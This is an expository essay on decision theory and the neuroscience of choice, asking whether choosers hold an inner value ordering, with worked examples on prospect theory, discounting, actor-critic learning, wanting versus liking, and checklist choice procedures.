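Prospect theory makes two main changes. People value outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, with losses counting for more than gains of the same size, and they weight outcomes by distorted probabilities. A chance p of winning x is then worth w(p) × v(x). Suppose v(x) is the amount of money, and the weights w(p) for 80%, 25% and 20% are 0.6, 0.29 and 0.26. In the first pair, the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 2,400, less than the certain 3,000. In the second, the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 1,040 and the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 870, so the theory fits the majority choice in both pairs.

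The two theories can also give different utilities for the same choice. Suppose Ana is indifferent between 36 euros and a 50% chance of 100 euros. If getting no money has a utility of 0 and getting 100 euros has a utility of 1, then 36 euros has a utility of 0.5 under expected utility theory. Under prospect theory, its utility is 0.42 if a 50% chance is given a weight of 0.42. Utility rises with money under both theories, but the curves have different shapes. A researcher looking for a quantity in Ana's brain that rises in step with her utility would therefore have two curves to look for, and couldn't tell from this choice which is right.

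Spurrett notes that critics of prospect theory complain that it has too many free parameters. A simple expected utility model needs one, for how sharply utility bends. A common version of prospect theory needs five: the bend for gains, the bend for losses, the extra weight on losses, and the distortion of probabilities for gains and for losses. Whoever fits it also has to choose a reference point. Adding parameters usually improves the fit whether or not the theory is true, so a fairer test is to fit them to some choices and predict others. The complaint is weaker for the 3,000 and 4,000 example, because expected utility theory can't fit that pair of choices with a utility function of any shape.

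### Where the noise goes

A defender of expected utility could still call one of those two choices a mistake. People often answer differently when they get the same question twice, so anyone who fits a model to real choices has to account for noise. Jevons already thought individual shoppers look capricious, and hoped their accidental variations would cancel out across a large population.

One approach keeps a fixed ranking and assumes the chooser sometimes picks the lower-ranked option by mistake. Another, random utility, lets the utilities themselves vary randomly. Suppose someone chooses A over B 75% of the time, and B over C 75% of the time. How often will they choose A over C?

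In the simplest fixed-ranking model, the chooser is equally likely to make an error in every choice. If the ranking is A, B, C and the error rate is 25%, the chooser takes A over C 75% of the time.

In a logit model, which is the most common form of random utility, errors get rarer as the gap in utility grows:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

A 75% share means odds of 3 to 1, so the utility gap between A and B is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The gap between B and C is also about 1.1. Adding the gaps multiplies the odds, so the odds of A over C are 9 to 1, and the chooser takes A 90% of the time.

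An experimenter can settle this by offering A against C. If the error rate is constant, the percentages show only the ranking, whereas in a logit model they also show how large the utility differences are relative to the noise. So if Ana sleeps better and chooses less erratically, the logit utilities fitted to her choices will be further apart, even if she likes the drinks as much as before.

A result of 90% would not show where in Ana the noise arises. Luce and Suppes placed the randomness in the act of choosing, while other theorists place it in whatever determines the choice, such as the preferences themselves. Both can arrive at the same formula. (Response times may help here, because they carry information that the choices lack.)

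Noise also changes how we should read Lichtenstein and Slovic's preference reversals, where people choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher. The reversals mostly run one way, which rules out carelessness as the explanation only if carelessness affects choosing and pricing equally. If pricing is noisier, someone who prefers the safer bet might choose it 90% of the time but price it higher only 60% of the time. If the two errors are independent, they choose the safer bet and price the riskier one higher in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of cases, and choose the riskier bet and price the safer one higher in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. A person with one stable preference can therefore produce a lopsided pattern much like the original one.

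O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, worked out which combinations of choices and valuations stable preferences allow, and compared them with 323 earlier experiments. Under their strictest assumptions, 45% of the experiments fell outside the allowed region, but only 20% did so by a statistically significant margin. They then ran a sharper test on data that had choices and valuations from the same people. Assuming that tastes and noise follow normal distributions, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The deviations had no overall direction, since choices looked more cautious than valuations in about half the groups and less cautious in the rest.

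The usual evidence for reversals is weaker than it looked, but the sharper test suggests that asking in a different way changes people's preferences, unless the result comes from the assumption about normal distributions. As O'Donoghue and colleagues stress, any test of whether preferences are stable also requires an assumption about the noise.

### Delay and the money pump

Most people would rather have money now than later. Jevons put this down to feeling, since he thought an expected pleasure affects us less the more distant and uncertain it is. Economists usually assume exponential discounting, where each day of waiting multiplies an amount's value by the same fraction. Many psychologists prefer a hyperbolic formula such as

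value = amount / (1 + delay in days).

Someone who follows this formula changes their mind as time passes:

| | Value of 50 | Value of 100, two days later |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 is available now | 50/1 = 50 | 100/3 = 33.3 |
| Both are ten days further off | 50/11 = 4.5 | 100/13 = 7.7 |

A hyperbolic discounter choosing between 50 and a payment of 100 two days later can prefer the 100 from a distance, then switch to the 50 once it is less than a day away. An exponential discounter never switches. With a daily factor of 0.7, the 50 is worth 50 if paid now, and the 100 is worth 49. Adding ten days to both delays multiplies both values by about 0.028, so the 50 stays slightly ahead.

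Economists regard this kind of switching as inconsistent, largely because it leaves people open to exploitation. The standard illustration is the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Suppes introduced in 1955 to argue that preferences should be transitive. Suppose Ana has a juice, and she prefers coffee to tea, tea to juice, and juice to coffee. She pays a colleague 10 cents to swap the juice for tea, then 10 cents each to swap the tea for coffee and the coffee for juice. She now has a juice again but 30 cents less, and the colleague can repeat the trades.

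A hyperbolic discounter can lose money in a similar way. Suppose Ana follows the formula above and holds a note that pays 50 in ten days. Her colleague offers to swap it for a note that pays 100 in twelve days, for a fee of 1. She values the new note at 7.7 and the old one at 4.5, so she accepts. Ten days later he offers her 50 in cash for the new note, for another fee of 1. The cash is worth 50 to her and the note only 33.3, so she accepts again. After the two fees she has 48, instead of the 50 she would have had by keeping the first note.

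This is a good reason not to want such preferences, but poor evidence that nobody has them. Ana might notice what her colleague is doing and refuse the last trade, and most people never meet anyone who tries this.

Behavioural psychologists see the same choices as lawful. They look for functions that fit behaviour, and once they estimate a few parameters, the hyperbolic formula predicts every choice, including the switch. In Spurrett's account, Chung and Herrnstein's 1967 work led psychologists to accept that a reward's value falls in inverse proportion to its delay.

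The two sides agree about what Ana does but differ over what counts as the same option. An economist describes the options by date, as 50 on the 10th and 100 on the 12th, and sees her reverse her ranking of them. A psychologist can describe them by delay, such as 50 now or 50 in ten days, and then all her choices fit one ranking. The money pump is an argument for using dates, because Ana loses the fees however anyone describes the options.

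Being open to a money pump over time isn't evidence against an inner ordering at the moment of choice. The formula gives each payment a single number at any one time, so Ana could have a complete, transitive ranking in her head every morning and still lose money to her colleague.

### Reinforcement and fitness

Other sciences describe the pattern in behaviour without using the economists' utility. Behaviourist psychologists use the term reinforcement, and define its strength by how it affects the way an animal divides its behaviour. If a rat presses a lever more often when the lever delivers saccharin, saccharin reinforces pressing, whether or not the rat enjoys it. As with utility, the evidence for reinforcement is the individual animal's behaviour.

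Animals trained by reinforcement do not always choose the best option. According to the matching law, an animal that gets twice as many rewards from the left lever as from the right gives the left about two thirds of its presses. An animal that ranked the levers and never erred would press the left one every time.

Biologists describe behaviour by its contribution to fitness, which is roughly success in leaving descendants. Fitness often agrees with utility and reinforcement, since animals that like food tend to outlive those that don't. The sweeteners and contraceptives mentioned earlier are exceptions. Animals will work for saccharin although it provides no energy, and people may want contraception although it lowers their chance of having children.

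Clutch size in birds is the opposite case, with a pattern in fitness but probably none in utility. A bird that lays more eggs has less food for each chick. If 60% of the chicks survive in a nest of five and 40% in a nest of seven, the smaller clutch leaves 3 survivors and the larger 2.8. Raising a large brood may also leave the parents with fewer young in later years. Spurrett cites substantial evidence that many species lay close to the number of eggs that gives parents the most surviving young over their lives. Yet there is little reason to think rewarding an individual bird would make it lay more. Behavioural ecologists count clutch size as behaviour, but psychologists and economists would do so only if it responded to rewards.

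The biologist John Maynard Smith thought fitness a more natural scale than utility, which he found somewhat artificial. But behavioural ecologists have mostly had to use stand-ins for fitness, such as the rate at which an animal takes in calories. They have had much less success comparing feeding with mating or with avoiding predators, although a common currency is supposed to make such comparisons possible.

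### Which descriptions compete

Two descriptions of the pattern in someone's choices compete when they predict different choices, or different frequencies of choice. Expected utility and prospect theory make different predictions about the choices involving the 3,000 and the 4,000, exponential and hyperbolic discounting about whether people switch as a payment draws near, and the logit and constant-error models about how often people choose A over C. In each case, at most one of the two can be right about a given chooser.

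Other descriptions of the same choices can be true together. Ana's lottery utility includes her ordinal ranking and adds to it. A bird that prefers the richer of two feeding patches may be following its revealed ordering, responding to reinforcement and improving its fitness at the same time. The stronger claim that animals always choose what is best for their fitness is false, because animals will choose saccharin, which tastes sweet but doesn't nourish them.

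That leaves cases where two theories assign different utilities, such as 0.5 and 0.42, to the same 36 euros. These numbers don't conflict as summaries of that one choice, but they do if we take them to measure the amount of something in Ana, because then at most one of the curves can have the right shape. According to Moscati (2023), in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, economists and philosophers have not agreed on whether to read utility functions this way. Jevons did read utility this way, so his theory could fit all of Ana's choices and still be wrong about why she made them.

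## What an ordering in the mechanism would be

Jevons thought that feelings of pleasure rank the goods a shopper might buy and bring about the purchase. Other writers have said the same of desires, rewards or expected utilities. To judge whether any of them is right about Ana, we first need to know what would count as finding an inner ordering in her.

### Four conditions

Spurrett's definition of a proximal currency already asks for states that carry information about the values of options, and for a selection process that uses this information. To make up an ordering, the states must also cover the options and rank them in a fairly stable way. This gives four conditions:

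- Information: the chooser has internal states that vary with how good the options are for it.
- Coverage: it has such a state for every option in question.
- Stability: the states rank the options, and the order of any two doesn't depend on what else is on the menu.
- Use: the ranking makes a difference to which option the chooser takes.

A chess program that scores positions meets all four. Suppose it has three legal moves, leading to positions that it scores at +0.4, +0.1 and −2. The scores carry information about its chances of winning, every move has one, and removing a move from the list would not reorder the other two. The program plays the move with the highest score, so anyone who swapped the top two scores in its memory would change what it plays. (Many real programs are less thorough. They stop examining a move once they can prove that it is no better than the best so far, so they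 find the best move without fully ranking the rest. They could still rank the rest by searching again.)

An airbag sensor has no ordering. It inflates the bag when the car slows down too abruptly, and it needs no connection to any other control system. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, argues that even if the sensor's signal represents a crash, it doesn't encode a value and nothing compares it with anything else. The signal could be said to encode a value, since it is strong exactly when inflating the bag is a good idea, but there is no second signal for leaving the bag folded that it could be ranked against.

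The giant sea slug is a harder case, because it has several foods to choose from and its behaviour looks like a preference. The hormone that stops it eating its own eggs carries information of a sort, since the level is high when eating would destroy the slug's offspring. But the hormone keeps the mouth still whatever is in front of it. If the slug came across squid while laying, it would presumably leave that too, so nothing in the slug ranks its eggs below squid. A slug that instead ranked its eggs low might still eat them if it was starving and had no other food.

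Ana's habit of pressing the leftmost lit button shows that the information condition needs tightening. To follow this habit, she needs an internal state that registers how far left each button is. Because the buttons run coffee, tea, juice, this state varies with how much she likes the drinks. It covers all of them, ranks them stably and determines which button she presses. Yet in this case the order was supposed to come from the machine. A natural repair is to require that the state would still track value if circumstances changed. Ana's state doesn't meet this requirement, because it would still rank the drinks by position if someone moved the buttons or a bad batch put her off coffee.

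An inner ordering can cover more or fewer of an animal's options. Spurrett points out that an animal can have detailed preferences among foods but switch between foraging and other activities without using preferences. Brooding herring gulls, for example, prefer some eggs to others, and they respond to size, shape, position and colour. That may be good evidence for an inner ordering of eggs, but it is not evidence for one that includes brooding and fleeing. Anyone who claims to have found an inner ordering therefore has to say which options it orders.

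A stable ranking stays the same when the menu changes but the animal's needs do not. It can still change with those needs. A thirsty animal ought to rank water higher than it did before, and Spurrett describes preferences as rankings of the actions available in a particular situation. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, require any ordinal scale of value in the brain to be stable in this way and also transitive. Spurrett is more lenient and allows that an animal can have preferences more or less consistently. His approach seems reasonable for small inconsistencies. But if adding a third laptop regularly reverses a shopper's ranking of the first two, the shopper has a ranking for each menu and no single ordering behind them.

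### A learner that never stores the values

Choosers can also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Hayden and Niv illustrate this with a learner that has four actions, which yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. One way to learn is to store the average amount of juice from each action and choose the action with the highest average. This learner would end up storing 1, 2, 3 and 3, and would meet all the conditions for an inner ordering.

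Hayden and Niv have in mind a learner called an actor–critic, a standard design in reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn from reward. The critic stores how much juice to expect in the present situation, averaged over what the learner tends to do there. The actor stores a weight for each action, and the learner is more likely to take an action with a higher weight. After each action, the learner subtracts the juice it expected from the juice it got, then raises that action's weight if the difference is positive and lowers it if the difference is negative.

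Suppose the learner starts by taking all four actions equally often, so that it expects 2.25 drops:

| Action | Juice | Juice minus expectation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.25 | falls |
| 2 | 2 | −0.25 | falls a little |
| 3 | 3 | +0.75 | rises |
| 4 | 3 | +0.75 | rises |

The learner then takes actions 3 and 4 more often, and the expectation climbs towards a value of 3. Until it reaches that value, each use of action 3 makes that action more likely next time. If action 3 gains an early lead by chance, the lead can grow until the learner hardly ever tries action 4. In Hayden and Niv's example, the weights end at 0, 0, 1 and 0.

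These weights produce the best possible behaviour, since the learner gets 3 drops every time. But nobody could work out from them that action 4 yields as much as action 3, or that action 2 yields twice as much as action 1. With different luck, the final weights would have been 0, 0, 0 and 1. The critic stores a value of about 3 drops, but this is the value of being in the situation and can't be used to compare the actions.

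Hayden and Niv use the example to argue against a stronger claim than that an inner ordering exists. They use "value" to mean a cardinal quantity that lets the brain compare any goods, so a ranking alone in the weights would not count as value. It would be enough for an inner ordering, though, so it is worth checking whether the weights contain one.

If action 3 were blocked, a learner that had stored the values 1, 2, 3 and 3 would switch to action 4 at once. The actor–critic gives all the remaining actions a weight of 0, so it can only pick among them at random until it has learned again. Its weights single out one action but do not rank the rest, so it fails on coverage.

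Hayden and Niv also give the weights 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2, which the learner might have before it has finished learning. If someone then blocked action 3, the learner would lean towards action 4, then 2, then 1, which is the right order. So graded tendencies can amount, at least roughly, to an inner ordering, though more practice can destroy it. This partly settles the dispute about Ana's early weeks at the machine. If each good cup strengthened a habit, whether that habit now contains an ordering depends on how much of the gradation has survived.

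The example also casts doubt on a test that Spurrett proposes. He takes the capacity to learn from reward as a sign that an animal has preferences, because such learning involves comparing expected with actual rewards. The actor–critic makes this comparison, but its expected reward is for the situation as a whole, not for each action. An animal built like this could learn well from reward without ranking its actions. Spurrett also considers a creature that cannot learn because evolution has fixed what it does in each situation. He says that if its fixed policy ranked several available actions, that would be close enough to having preferences. The unfinished weights would meet this standard, but weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 would not.

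A learner of this kind can produce Ana's whole record. Three drinks make four menus of two or more, and she could have learned a separate response to each. She would then have a complete revealed ordering without an inner ranking of the three drinks.

### Do people learn this way?

Hayden and Niv cite two experiments as evidence that people do. In a 2011 study by Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw, participants chose between two options that paid off with different probabilities, and after each choice they saw what both would have paid. Their behaviour fitted a model that raises one option's score whenever it lowers the other's. So did signals in the striatum, a deep brain structure important for learning from reward. Such a model tracks which option is better and by how much, but not how good either one is.

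A later experiment complicates this reading. If a brain signal encodes the difference between an outcome and an expected value, it should rise with the outcome and fall with the expectation. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* reports both effects in the striatum, whereas Li and Daw had found no effect of expectation. Participants in the later experiment also learned how the options compared rather than how good each was. But they seem to have stored the comparison as an expected value relative to the alternative, which is more than a tendency to act.

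In the other experiment, reported in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015), 28 people learned to choose between abstract symbols that always came in the same pairs. In some pairs, one symbol won 50 cents 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time. In others, one symbol lost 50 cents 25% of the time and the other 75% of the time. For half of the pairs, participants also saw what the symbol they had rejected would have won or lost. Afterwards they had to pick the more valuable symbol in every possible pairing, including pairings of symbols they had never seen together.

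Among the symbols learned with full feedback, people chose the one that lost 25% of the time more often than the one that won 25% of the time, even though the first loses an average of 12.5 cents per choice and the second earns 12.5 cents. Hayden and Niv argue that this preference makes no sense if people had learned values, but does if they had learned what to choose. In their original pairs, the symbol that seldom lost was the one to pick and the symbol that seldom won was the one to avoid.

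Palminteri and colleagues had considered and rejected that explanation. During learning, people picked the better symbol about equally often whether the pair involved gains or losses. If the final test only reflected these habits, people would have chosen the two better symbols equally often. Instead, they chose the symbol that won 75% of the time more often than the one that lost 25% of the time. The reversal between the two middle symbols also appeared only when people had seen both outcomes.

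Their own explanation is that people learn the value of each symbol relative to the average for its pair. The true averages are +25 cents for the gain pairs and −25 cents for the loss pairs, a gap of 50 cents. In the model that fitted the choices best, people with full feedback had learned a gap of only about 34 cents. Splitting this evenly, we can subtract 17 cents from each gain symbol and add 17 cents to each loss symbol:

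| Symbol | Average payment (cents) | Relative to its pair (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Wins 75% of the time | +37.5 | +20.5 |
| Wins 25% of the time | +12.5 | −4.5 |
| Loses 25% of the time | −12.5 | +4.5 |
| Loses 75% of the time | −37.5 | −20.5 |

The right-hand column ranks the symbols in the order people's choices suggested. Without full feedback, the learned gap was only about 22 cents, which makes the two middle symbols almost equal and predicts no clear reversal.

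This explanation accounts for more of the data than habit does. If it is right, these people did have an inner ordering of the symbols, one that disagreed with the money. An ordering can be wrong about what it ranks, just as a chess program can overrate a position. (The test was also hypothetical, since no money depended on it, although the instructions asked people to choose as if it did.)

*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) provides better evidence of learning without values. It reanalyses seven data sets from 594 people. In most of them, participants saw two to six pictures, of animals for example, and had to learn which of three keys was correct for each. With six pictures, people could not hold everything in mind, so some slower kind of learning had to help.

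Collins looked at which wrong keys people pressed. Each picture had two, and someone who learns values should avoid the one that has failed more often. People did this when they had few pictures to learn. When they had six, in most of the data, they were about as likely to press the wrong key they had tried more often as the one they had tried less. Late in learning, participants in two of the datasets even tended to repeat their earlier mistakes.

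The best-fitting model combined a fast but limited working memory with a slow habit process. The habit process strengthens the link between a picture and whatever key the person pressed, right or wrong. In simulations, it performs at chance by itself. When combined with a working memory that guides the person towards good choices, it strengthens those choices more often and ends up favouring them, much as a process that learned values would. Collins allows that people may learn values as well, since a model that adds value learning to the other two processes can also reproduce the pattern of mistakes, though it fits less well.

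These habits are stronger for better keys, but only because memory has guided the choice of keys. If the correct key changed, the habit would stay stronger for the old one until memory had led to enough presses of the new key to outweigh the earlier ones. The habits therefore track the quality of the keys only weakly, though better than Ana's sense of left and right, which would never adjust.

Researchers have also found a signal in the brains of mice that could train such habits. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) had mice move left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the mice moved towards one side. This response shrank as the sound came to predict the movement, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise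 replaced the sound. Making the reward larger or smaller than usual did not significantly change the response. Triggering the dopamine artificially biased the mice towards repeating the movement they had made in response to that sound. The researchers also found that this signal cannot support learning from reward without a second signal driven by reward.

Mice may learn directly what to do in simpler tasks too. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, a cue predicted a reward after a short delay, and direct policy learning explained the mice's learning better than value learning did. But the task gave the mice no options to compare, so it is only indirect evidence about whether they would rank options.

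Some human and animal behavior, then, likely comes from tendencies that do not rank the options by value. But none of these experiments shows that people choose entirely without an ordering. The working memory in Collins's model depends on outcomes, and Palminteri and colleagues' participants compared symbols they had never seen together.

### Motivational strength

Philosophers usually discuss inner orderings in terms of the strength of motives or desires. Spurrett notes that anyone who thinks there is always a fact about which of two desires is stronger, or whether they are equal, is committed to a common currency. Those who hold this view usually also claim that people act on their strongest desire.

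In his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid attacked the claim that our motives determine what we do because the strongest always prevails. He asked how its defenders knew which motive was strongest. If they meant the one that prevailed, they were only saying that the motive that prevails is the one that prevails. If they meant something else, they needed another way to measure strength.

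Suppose Ana craves coffee but has promised her doctor that she'll cut down, and she chooses tea. If we call her wish to keep the promise stronger only because she acted on it, we explain no more than Bain did by saying that the greater pleasure decides.

Reid offered two other ways to measure a motive's strength, by how much effort it takes to resist and by how good a reason we have to follow it. He thought the strongest motive by either measure sometimes loses. Ana's craving may have been much harder to resist than her promise, yet she resisted it. On another day she might drink the coffee while knowing she has better reason to take tea. Reid compared motives to advocates in a courtroom, where it would be poor reasoning to call one the more powerful speaker just because the judge ruled for that side.

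He also pointed out that we often choose without a stronger motive for one option than another. Someone who has to pay a guinea and has two hundred in a purse picks one without difficulty, though none is better than the rest. This is less of a problem for an inner ordering, which can contain ties as long as something else breaks them. But it means the ordering can't explain every detail of what people do.

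The American philosopher Donald Davidson stated the link between wanting and acting more carefully in "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970). His principle is roughly that if someone wants to do x more than y, and believes they are free to do either, they will do x intentionally if they do either one intentionally. He added a second principle, that anyone who judges x better than y wants to do x more. Together these seem to rule out weakness of will, in which someone freely does what they judge to be worse.

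Davidson kept both principles. He held that weak-willed people judge one action better in the light of all their reasons, but do not judge it better outright. If Ana drinks the coffee, she may believe that everything she knows favours tea but still judge outright that coffee is better. She then does what she wants more, so her weakness is no exception to the link between wanting and acting.

His conditions about freedom and intention make the principle more precise, but they don't answer Reid. If the only evidence that Ana wanted the coffee more is that she took it, the principle cannot be false. One remedy is to measure her wants on other occasions, for instance by offering her lottery tickets on Monday, and predict which drink she takes on Tuesday. The principle could then turn out to be false, but a successful prediction would show only that some of her choices agree with others, which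 is a pattern fact.

Alfred Mele has defended a bolder view in "Motivational Strength" (1998) and *Motivation and Agency* (2003). He regards strength as a causal property that a desire has whether or not it wins. The strength of a magnet is similar. If two magnets pull on a steel ball from opposite sides, we may judge which is stronger by watching where the ball goes. But each magnet has its strength before the ball moves, and would have it with no other magnet in the room, so the movement is evidence of the strength and doesn't define it. In the same way, Ana's craving could be stronger than her wish to keep her promise even if a fire alarm goes off before she presses anything.

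Mele's view also allows for self-control. In one example, Ian is watching golf on television when he thinks he should be painting his shed. He wants to keep watching more than he wants to paint. If people always do what they most want, it is hard to see how he could make himself get up. Mele answers that telling himself to get up is a separate action, which Ian can do while still watching. His desire to give himself the order doesn't have to be stronger than his desire to watch, but giving the order may change which of the other two desires is stronger.

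This is a good reply to the charge that talk of strength must be empty, but it doesn't show that desires have strengths of this kind, or that every pair of desires can be compared. We can measure a magnet's strength with an instrument before we bring in the ball. Mele's view makes it reasonable to look for something similar in people, but Hayden and Niv doubt that anyone has found it in the brain.

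### Pleasure, desire, reward and utility

If Ana does have an inner ordering, there are several quantities that it could be an ordering of:

| Candidate | What it would measure | When she has it |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | How good the drink feels | While drinking |
| Strength of desire | How strongly she is moved to take it | Before choosing |
| Reward | What she receives, as a signal for learning | After choosing |
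| Expected utility | How good the possible results are, weighted by their chances | Before choosing |

The times in the last column rule out some simple versions. This morning's pleasure and reward come too late to affect this morning's choice. Only a memory of earlier pleasure or reward, or an expectation of more, could affect it. A theory in which pleasure determines the choice must therefore be about expected pleasure, and must include an account of how Ana forms the expectation.

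The candidates could still be one quantity under several names, though Spurrett thinks this unlikely. If they are different, he argues, they cannot all be what settles the choice, because we would then have more explanation than we need. He mentions mountaineering, which people pursue with great determination although it involves a lot of pain. Someone who thinks pleasure settles the choice can answer that the view from the summit, or the pride afterwards, outweighs the cold. But if they add enough later pleasure to fit every climb, they are in the position Reid described, because they are setting the amount of pleasure to match the choice it is supposed to explain.

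Experiments by the American neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues are harder to explain away. They separate "liking", the pleasure an animal gets from something, from "wanting", the motivation to approach it and work for it. To measure liking, they watch a rat's face when they put a liquid into its mouth. Rats stick out their tongues and lick when the taste is sweet and gape when it is bitter, and human babies react similarly.

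In work that Berridge and Terry Robinson reviewed in 1998, rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the striatum stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. They still made the normal expressions of liking when sugar solution reached their mouths. In a 2003 study, Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues tested mice with a mutation that raises their dopamine. These mice ran to a sweet reward faster and were distracted less often than ordinary mice, but showed no more liking when they tasted sugar. So how strongly an animal seeks a food can change without a change in how much it likes it.

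Someone who thinks that pleasure determines choice could reply that facial expressions measure only the pleasure an animal is having, whereas its choices depend on the pleasure it expects. Berridge and Mike Robinson tested something close to this in 2013. They taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of extremely salty water, which the rats found disgusting, and the rats learned to turn away from the lever. They then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled at it, before they had tasted the salt in their new state. Their only memories of that salt were unpleasant, so remembered pleasure could not have drawn them. The need for salt may itself have made them expect to enjoy it, but that expectation would not have come from past enjoyment.

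Spurrett reports that most brain scientists who work on learning and choice now accept that wanting is separate from pleasure, and think that only wanting could make sense of behaviour as following a representation of value. Some researchers on pleasure and pain still hold that pleasure and pain are the common currency in which options are compared. The evidence favours wanting, at least for what rats approach and how hard they work for it.

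However, Berridge's "wanting" is not quite what Davidson meant by wanting one thing more than another. It need not be conscious, and it can conflict with a person's considered desires. Some people with addictions feel strongly drawn to a drug that they no longer enjoy and sincerely wish to give up. If Ana's craving for coffee is like this, "strength of desire" refers to two quantities, and anyone who claims that it determines choice has to specify which one.

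## Why the same choices can come from different processes

Pleasure, craving or habit could lead Ana to choose coffee, and her record at the machine might look the same in each case. Economists and philosophers have shown that very different processes can produce the same choice from every menu, and that a chooser with one fixed inner ranking can make choices that fit no ranking.

### Two ways to pick a drink

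Ben and Carla work in Ana's office and buy their drinks from a kiosk downstairs. Both like cold drinks and sweet drinks, but care more about the cold. Ben first checks whether any drink on sale is cold and, if so, ignores the warm ones. He then checks whether any remaining drink is sweet and, if so, ignores the others. Carla gives each drink 2 points if it is cold and 1 if it is sweet, and takes the drink with the highest total.

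| Drink | Cold? | Sweet? | Carla's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cola | yes | yes | 3 |
| Iced water | yes | no | 2 |
| Hot chocolate | no | yes | 1 |
| Black coffee | no | no | 0 |

Four drinks make 11 menus of two or more, and Ben and Carla buy the same drink from every one, although only Carla computes a total. Their choices match because Carla's 1 point for sweetness can't make up for the 2 points a warm drink lacks, and Ben's second question can't bring back a drink he has already dropped.

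We can't work out the points from her purchases, because she would buy the same drinks with any two positive numbers, as long as the larger one was for cold.

Ben probably has an inner ordering too. His questions rank any two drinks the same way whatever else is on sale, and they determine what he buys. When all four drinks are available, he never compares hot chocolate with black coffee, but he would if they were the only two left. But he has no common currency, because no state in him registers a single quantity that all the drinks have.

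### Choosing by checklist

Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *A million answers to twenty questions*, showed that procedures like Ben's are nearly equivalent to maximizing utility. They call such a procedure a checklist. A property is any set of options, such as the cold drinks, and a checklist is a fixed sequence of properties P(1), P(2) and so on. Write M₀ for the menu and Mᵢ for the options that survive step i. At each step:

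- If some option in Mᵢ₋₁ has property P(i), Mᵢ contains only the options in Mᵢ₋₁ that have it.
- If none does, Mᵢ is the same as Mᵢ₋₁.

The chooser takes whatever is left once no later property would remove anything.

In the most general form of the theorem, choices fit some checklist if and only if they maximize a complete and transitive ranking. This allows infinitely long checklists that nobody could finish. In a 2008 version of the paper, Mandler and colleagues therefore also consider checklists that settle every menu in a finite number of steps, and prove two results about them:

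1. Anyone who uses such a checklist chooses as if they were maximizing a utility function.
2. Anyone who maximizes a utility function could make the same choices with such a checklist, as long as every menu is finite.

A checklist yields a ranking because, of any two drinks, the one with a "yes" on the first question where they differ ranks higher. The answers can also serve as utilities. If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, Ben's answers for the four drinks are 11, 10, 01 and 00, which are Carla's totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in binary.

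The checklist has to be the same for every menu. Mandler and colleagues imagine a camera shopper who looks first at the top shelf, then at price, then at colour. This shopper could choose different cameras in two stores that stock the same ones on different shelves, so the choices need not fit any ranking of cameras.

A checklist can also be short, because each extra question doubles the number of levels it can distinguish. Twenty questions are enough for a million levels. Herbert Simon, who pioneered the study of how people decide with limited time and computing power, thought that maximizing utility might be too demanding for people. Mandler and colleagues reply that someone can maximize utility by answering a few yes-or-no questions, without any arithmetic.

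The questions may be very strange, however. Suppose the kiosk gives some drinks away, and Carla adds 1.5 points for a free drink. She now buys iced water rather than take a free black coffee (2 points against 1.5), but takes a free hot chocolate over iced water (2.5 against 2). Ben could not imitate her by asking "cold?", "sweet?" and "free?" in any order:

- If he asks about cold first, he takes the water over the free hot chocolate.
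- If he asks about free first, he takes the free coffee over the water.
- If he asks about sweet first, he takes hot chocolate over water even when he has to pay for both.

The theorem still guarantees a checklist. There are eight kinds of drink, so three yes-or-no questions are enough. The first is whether the drink has at least two of the three good properties. The second must pick out drinks that are both cold and free, along with drinks whose only good property is being cold or being free. It is hard to believe that anyone sorts drinks this way.

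You can also build the checklist by asking whether each drink is at least as good as tea, at least as good as juice, and so on. But a person who can answer these questions already has a ranking. So the theorem better supports the claim that a person without a common currency can make orderly choices than the claim that anyone who makes orderly choices might be using a checklist.

### Random shoppers

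The economist Gary Becker showed in "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory" (1962) that orderly demand doesn't require shoppers to rank anything. Suppose apples cost 1 euro, oranges cost 2, and each shopper has 10 euros. Each spends a random share of the money on apples, with all shares equally likely, and the rest on oranges. The average shopper then spends 5 euros on each fruit and buys 5 apples and 2.5 oranges. If the prices swap, the averages become 2.5 apples and 5 oranges. On average, shoppers buy less of the fruit that has become more expensive, although none of them responded to the price on purpose.

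Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, gives a more general derivation. Let α be the share of income I that a shopper spends on oranges. The shopper then buys (1 − α)I/p apples at price p, and αI/q oranges at price q. If α averages ᾱ across shoppers, average purchases are

(1 − ᾱ)I/p apples and ᾱI/q oranges.

The shoppers' average purchases are exactly what someone maximizing the utility function U(a, o) = a^(1−ᾱ) × o^ᾱ would buy, where a and o are the numbers of apples and oranges and ᾱ is the average share of income spent on oranges. The shares need not be uniformly distributed, but their distribution must not change with prices or income. There must also be enough shoppers for the averages to be stable.

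Individual shoppers are much less consistent than their average. If a shopper buys at random at each of the two sets of prices above, her purchases break the weak axiom when she buys fewer than 3⅓ apples while apples are cheap and fewer than 3⅓ oranges while oranges are cheap, because each basket would have cost less than 10 euros at the other prices. Each of these has a probability of 1/3, so she breaks the axiom with probability 1/9. Over many budgets she would almost certainly break it, though the average purchases would still fit one utility function.

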